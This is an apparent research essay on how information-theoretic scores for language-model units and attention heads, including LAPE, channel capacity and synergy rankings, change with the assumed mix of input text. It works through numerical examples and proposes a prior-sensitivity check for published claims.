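The event has to stay the same throughout, because setting a new percentile threshold for each mix would change the event as well as the prior. The threshold also needs to be chosen carefully. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a threshold of zero misses some neurons. Some of these are positive in most languages and negative in the one they distinguish. If such a neuron were perfectly reliable and ten languages were equally common, a positive value would provide only log₂(10/9), or 0.15 bits, about the language, while a negative value would provide 3.3 bits. Other neurons are positive in every language, and only the size of their activation varies by language.

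Step 3 takes the most work. An event rate of 0.1% produces only about 100 events in 100,000 tokens, which leaves a standard error of roughly 10% of that rate even if the tokens are independent. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so the researcher should estimate the error by resampling whole documents. The samples should also include each class in the forms the model will receive. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that adding context to a prompt or wrapping it in other text changed the set of active features more than small local edits did. A unit may therefore respond differently to a code file than to the same code pasted into a question.

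### The check on one unit

Suppose a unit has an event on 20% of code tokens, 1% of prose tokens and 0.1% of other tokens. The main mix is 10% code, 80% prose and 10% other text, so the firing frequency is

f = 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.001 = 0.0281

Code accounts for 71.2% of the activations, prose for 28.5% and other text for 0.4%. Brenner and colleagues' formula then gives the information about the class:

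0.712 × log₂(0.712/0.10) + 0.285 × log₂(0.285/0.80) + 0.004 × log₂(0.004/0.10) = 2.015 − 0.424 − 0.017 = 1.57 bits per activation

A programming assistant might process 60% code, 30% prose and 10% other text. The same unit carries 0.59 bits per activation in that mix and 0.62 in a mix of 1% code, 89% prose and 10% other text.

The two low figures have opposite causes. When code makes up 60% of the text, 97% of activations fall on code, so an activation reliably indicates code. But code was already the most likely class, so even a perfect indicator would convey only log₂(1/0.6), or 0.74 bits. When code makes up 1% of the text, a perfect indicator would convey 6.6 bits, but this unit is no longer reliable, because prose is so common that its 1% event rate produces 81% of the activations.

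As with the Arabic feature, the figure peaks between these extremes. With other text held at 10%, it peaks when code makes up about 10.5% of tokens. The main mix has almost exactly that share of code, so a report that gave only the 1.57 bits would show nearly the highest value that any share of code could produce.

We need another unit to test a ranking. The comparison unit in the table has an event on 0.1% of code tokens, 1% of prose tokens and 10% of other tokens.

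| Code / prose / other | Code unit: bits per activation | Comparison unit: bits per activation | Code unit: bits per token | Comparison unit: bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 80 / 10% | 1.57 | 0.96 | 0.047 | 0.018 |
| 60 / 30 / 10% | 0.59 | 1.85 | 0.080 | 0.026 |
| 1 / 89 / 10% | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.007 | 0.016 |

The code unit ranks first by both measures in the main mix. It loses first place by bits per activation in both of the other mixes, but by bits per token only when code is rare.

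Changing the classes also changes the result. If the researcher drops other text from the main mix and scales up the remaining classes, the code unit's information falls from 1.57 bits to 1.45. Splitting a class can have a larger effect. Suppose half of the code is Python and half is Java, and the unit has an event on 40% of Python tokens and no Java tokens. The rate for code as a whole is still 20%, but an activation now carries 2.29 bits about the class. *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, a study of models that process tables of data, similarly warns that its measure of a neuron's selectivity for one concept tends to give higher scores when the set of concepts is smaller.

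The check would be useless if it allowed every possible mix. For these three classes, the code unit's bits per activation range from zero, when all the text belongs to one class, to about 3.8, when 2% of tokens are code and the rest are other text. The researcher therefore has to explain why each mix is plausible, and should choose the mixes before computing the results. Critics could fairly object that this replaces one debatable prior with several. But the event rates for each class don't depend on the mix, so a reader who has them can quickly try any other mix.

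### What researchers report now

Some published scores contain a fixed prior that is easy to overlook. Language Activation Probability Entropy (LAPE) is a common way to find neurons that respond to particular languages. As *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) describes it, the researcher measures how often a neuron's activation is above zero in each language, divides these rates by their sum, and takes the entropy of the result. A low entropy means the neuron is active mainly in a few languages.

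Dividing by the sum gives the probability of each language after an activation, provided that all the languages were equally common beforehand. For k languages, and with the entropy in bits, it follows that

bits per activation about the language = log₂ k − LAPE

LAPE is therefore a constant minus the bits per activation under a uniform prior. Real text collections are far from uniform across languages, and the score also depends on which languages the researcher includes. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) point out this dependence in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* and apply LAPE to two sets of languages. One contains English, Spanish, French, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Japanese and Chinese, and the other contains English and nine South Asian languages.

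A neuron that responded equally to any text in the Latin alphabet, and to nothing else, would be active in five of the seven languages in the first set. An activation would carry log₂(7/5), or 0.49 bits. In the other set only English uses the Latin alphabet, so the activation would carry log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and the neuron would look like a perfect detector of English.

Mondal and colleagues propose an alternative that ranks neurons by how often they exceed a high percentile of activation in one language. This ranking doesn't depend on the other languages, but without a comparison to them, a neuron that is very active in every language could rank highly for all of them. The two methods selected largely different neurons.

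A fixed prior is easier to defend when the number is only a step towards something else. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, calculates how much a feature's firing reveals about which of two datasets a text comes from. If the feature fires with probability p_A in one dataset and p_B in the other, and H is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome, the information is

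j = H[(p_A + p_B)/2] − ½H(p_A) − ½H(p_B)

The prior in j is the assumption that half the texts come from each dataset. For a feature that fires 20% of the time in dataset A and 1% of the time in B, j is 0.083 bits. If only 1% of texts came from A, the mutual information would be 0.006 bits. But Morise sums j over all features to measure the distance between two datasets, then uses that distance to design small changes to a model's activations that steer its output towards one of them. This purpose doesn't depend on how often each kind of text occurs in the world, and the method can be judged by the output. In one test, Morise steered a Llama model towards seven types of question without naming the type in the prompt. For four of them, the best setting produced the intended type more than 90% of the time, as judged by another language model.

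The closest thing to a prior-sensitivity check was done on whole models rather than individual units. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much information language models' internal states carry about the surrounding tokens. The paper describes its estimates as valid only for a particular sample of text, and most of them use 10,000 passages from C4, a broad crawl of the web. For one model, OLMo2 7B, the analysis was repeated on Tulu, a collection used to train chat models, and on MMLU, a set of exam questions.

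The information was higher on Tulu and MMLU than on C4, possibly because those collections cover narrower domains. The main finding held on all three collections. The model first gained information about the text that follows, then lost information about the text that came before. Tishby and Zaslavsky predicted these two phases in 2015, before Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported them in small networks. The choice of text therefore changed the absolute values but not the shape of the curve, which is what such a check should reveal. Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 models and found that those whose states kept less irrelevant information tended to score better on benchmarks. The three-collection test covers only one model, so it doesn't show whether the 47 would rank in the same order on other text.

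Conklin and colleagues also ran a test that comes close to changing the prior over tokens. They weighted tokens equally, rather than by frequency, when averaging, and again found the two phases. But the overall distribution of the model's states still came from text with natural token frequencies. A full change of prior would alter both the weights and this distribution. They note that the equal-weight result is not a true mutual information.

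### Is the training text the natural prior?

The best argument against requiring several priors is that one prior, the distribution of the training text, is special. Training adjusted the weights to reduce the model's average error on that text, so a unit that responds to code took its present form partly because of how much of the text was code. If every researcher used the training text, their figures would also share a reference point.

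In practice, the reference point is hard to find. Many developers publish a model's weights without disclosing its training mix. Even for OLMo2, which is unusually open, Conklin and colleagues used C4 as a stand-in for the full training data because it makes up a substantial part of it. Most models also go through several stages of training, each with its own mix. A chat model is trained on web text, then on example conversations, and often through reinforcement learning, which rewards its good answers. The definition of mutual information doesn't specify how to combine these mixes.

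A fully disclosed training mix suits a researcher who wants to know why training produced a unit, but someone who wants to use the unit to monitor a model needs to know the mix of text the model will process in use. If an operator relied on the code unit to flag code, 71% of its alarms would be correct in the main mix but only 18% in the mix with 1% code. A figure computed from the training text would not show this drop.

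When models are compared, a difference in their figures can come from the models or from the texts used. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports, for each feature, the share of its total activation that comes from its top 30 tokens. The average share was 40% in a layer of Gemma 3 4B and 71% in a layer of Gemma 3 12B. But the two averages come from different collections of step-by-step reasoning, and the collection used for the 4B figure generally gave lower shares for the same model and layer. A reader who saw only the averages might attribute the whole difference to model size.

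A weaker objection is that the check takes too much work. Conklin and colleagues needed between 10 minutes on two high-end processors and 70 minutes on eight to run 10,000 passages through a model, depending on its size. One such run gives event rates for every unit, and researchers can recompute the bits for another mix without running the model again. Most of the work is defining the classes and collecting enough text in the rare ones. That could be too much to ask of a researcher who is starting to search thousands of units for a few worth studying, but it is a modest requirement for a number in the final paper.

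### Channel capacity gives every noiseless unit the same score

Gershon and colleagues avoided choosing a prior for monkey neurons by reporting channel capacity. This does not work for on-off units in a language model, because every noiseless unit that can take both states has the same capacity of 1 bit per token, whether it detects Arabic, a rare disease or an arbitrary set of unrelated tokens. If a text that turns the unit on and a text that leaves it off are equally likely, the unit's state identifies the text and so carries 1 bit, which is the most a unit with two states can carry.

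Capacity distinguishes between units if the inputs are classes rather than individual texts, because variation within a class then acts as noise. The code unit reaches its capacity of 0.109 bits per token with a mix of about 39% code, 61% other text and no prose. The comparison unit's capacity is 0.051 bits per token. These figures are upper limits for the three classes and the measured event rates. But nobody runs a model on text without prose, and comparing capacities also misses that the code unit carries less than half as much information as the comparison unit when code is rare.

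The limits also depend on how finely the researcher divides the text. If the code unit responds only to Python, as in the earlier example, its capacity is higher when Python is a separate class than when all code is one class. As the classes become narrower, the capacity of any noiseless on-off unit rises towards 1 bit. A researcher who uses capacity therefore has to choose the classes instead of the mix. Capacity also sets no limit on bits per activation or bits per spike.

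Adding noise to continuous activations would restore differences between units, but the capacity would then depend on the amount of noise.

### Rankings of attention heads

Many claims about units depend only on how the units rank. For example, the claim that one unit carries more information than another still holds if a change of prior doubles both figures.

Some rankings hold under every prior. A unit with half the code unit's event rate in every class (10% for code, 0.5% for prose and 0.05% for other text) is equivalent to the code unit with half its activations ignored at random. Discarding activations at random cannot add information, so this unit never carries more bits per token than the code unit, whatever the mix. The two units always have the same bits per activation, because that measure depends only on the ratios between a unit's event rates. The code unit and the comparison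 unit are not related in this way, and their ranking changes with the mix.

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test because it ranks attention heads by how information flows between them. Information that two sources carry about something else is redundant if it is available from either source alone, and synergistic if it is available only from both together.

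The balance between redundancy and synergy depends on the prior, even when the rule connecting the units is fixed. Suppose a later unit is active exactly when two earlier units, X and Y, are both active. If the four combinations of X and Y are equally likely, the pair carries 0.81 bits about the later unit. Either one alone carries 0.31 bits, which are redundant, and the remaining 0.50 bits are synergistic. Now suppose that in the text X and Y are always both active or both silent, equally often. Either one then determines the later unit, so the pair carries 1 bit, all of it redundant.

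Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues gave each model 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories, from correcting grammar to writing stories about empathy. The model wrote a 100-token response to each prompt. At every token, the researchers recorded the length of each attention head's output vector to measure the head's activity. For every pair of heads, they then estimated how much synergistic and redundant information persisted from one token to the next. They averaged these estimates over the prompts and over each head's partners, ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and scored each head by the difference between its two ranks.

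Heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. The pattern appeared in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model where the researchers compared experts instead of heads. In Pythia-1B, it was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually.

This agreement is good evidence that the pattern is not specific to one model. It also offers a little evidence about the prior, since each model wrote its own responses and the text therefore varied somewhat. But every model received the same 60 prompts, which are listed in an appendix, and the study does not report whether the ranking changes between categories or with new prompts.

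There is reason to expect some change, because Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe synergy as "highly sensitive to the specific input signals". Rosas also co-authored the attention-head study. Riedl and Rosas add that no single way of dividing information into synergy and redundancy is best for every purpose, and that the head scores reflect only pairs. The head scores also depend on measuring activity by the length of a head's output, so a head whose output changed direction but not length would seem to carry no information. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that length is a simplification.

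With almost no extra work, the researchers could run a first check by computing a separate ranking for each of the six categories and measuring how well the rankings agree. Ten responses of 100 tokens give only 1,000 time steps per category, so some disagreement would come from sampling error. The researchers could estimate how much by comparing rankings from two halves of the same category. A broad claim about layers might well hold even if many individual heads changed rank, because averaging over the heads in a layer removes much of the variation.

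### Information carried and information used

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then switched off the heads they had ranked, one after another, and fed the damaged model the responses that the intact model had written, so that both processed the same text. They measured how far the damaged model's next-token probabilities moved from the original ones. Removing the most synergistic heads first changed these probabilities more than removing heads in random order. In a separate test, adding noise to the 25% most synergistic heads lowered accuracy on a set of mathematics problems more than adding noise to random heads or to the most redundant ones.

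Switching off a unit in this way, called ablation, tests whether the rest of the model uses its signal, which a bit count cannot show. Even a unit with few bits can be essential on the rare tokens where it acts. The mathematics result gives some support to the ranking, because heads chosen from 60 everyday prompts mattered on different text. But it cannot show whether the same heads would have ranked highest with other prompts.

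Training gave a similar result. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues trained only half of a small model's heads on mathematics. With reinforcement learning, training the most synergistic half improved the model more than training the most redundant half or a random half. With supervised training, in which the model imitates written solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference. How important a unit seems can therefore depend partly on the test.

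Ablation results also depend on the prompts. Switching off the code unit would directly affect at most 1% of prose tokens, and others only through those, so the unit could appear to do almost nothing in a test on novels.

In one real example, Mondal and colleagues adapted Llama 3.1 to two tasks, using English training examples, and set to zero the neurons that LAPE had linked to a target language. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell only from 75.0% to 74.4% in Hindi and from 80.5% to 79.8% in Vietnamese. On a test of finding answers in a passage, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 38% to 23% in Hindi and from 41% to 32% in Vietnamese. They conclude that setting neurons to zero does not greatly harm performance, which fits the first task much better than the second.

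The replacement value also matters. In Llama 3.1, zero was above the 75th percentile of the activations that Mondal and colleagues recorded, so setting a neuron to zero often raised its activation. When they used the 10th percentile instead, exact answers in Vietnamese fell to 10%.

Removing one unit at a time can also miss units that matter mainly in combination. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) examined ten attention heads in GPT-2 that help the model identify which of two people receives something in a sentence. The researchers tested all 1,024 combinations of the heads, replacing each excluded head's output with its average. Three of the heads had almost no effect individually but contributed substantially in pairs.

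A researcher could measure in bits how much a later layer uses a unit by setting the unit's state at random, independently of the text, and calculating the mutual information between that state and the later layer's activity. Any information found would have to pass through the unit, which would exclude cases where the unit and the later layer merely respond to the same words. But the researcher would still have to choose how often to switch the unit on and which texts to run in the background, so the result would need its own prior-sensitivity check.

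### Which claims should need the check

Requiring the check in every paper that mentions bits would be excessive. Morise's equal priors do no harm because the method is judged by the text it produces. A claim about one named collection needs only that collection. For example, a researcher may report that a feature carries 7 bits about Arabic script in the Pile without testing any other mix, as long as the sentence includes "in the Pile".

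The check should be required when someone presents a number of bits as a property of the unit itself, or compares absolute figures from different models or text collections. It should also be required when people will act on a ranking, for example by deleting the lowest-ranked units or monitoring the highest-ranked ones. A different mix of inputs could reverse their decision, as it reversed the order of the two units in the table.

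The minimum requirement would be to define the event and give a table of its rate in each class, with the number of tokens and documents behind each rate. Reviewers could then test mixes of classes that the researcher had not considered, including mixes that did not exist when the paper appeared. The table would not cover classes that nobody sampled, so the paper should also state which likely kinds of text are missing.
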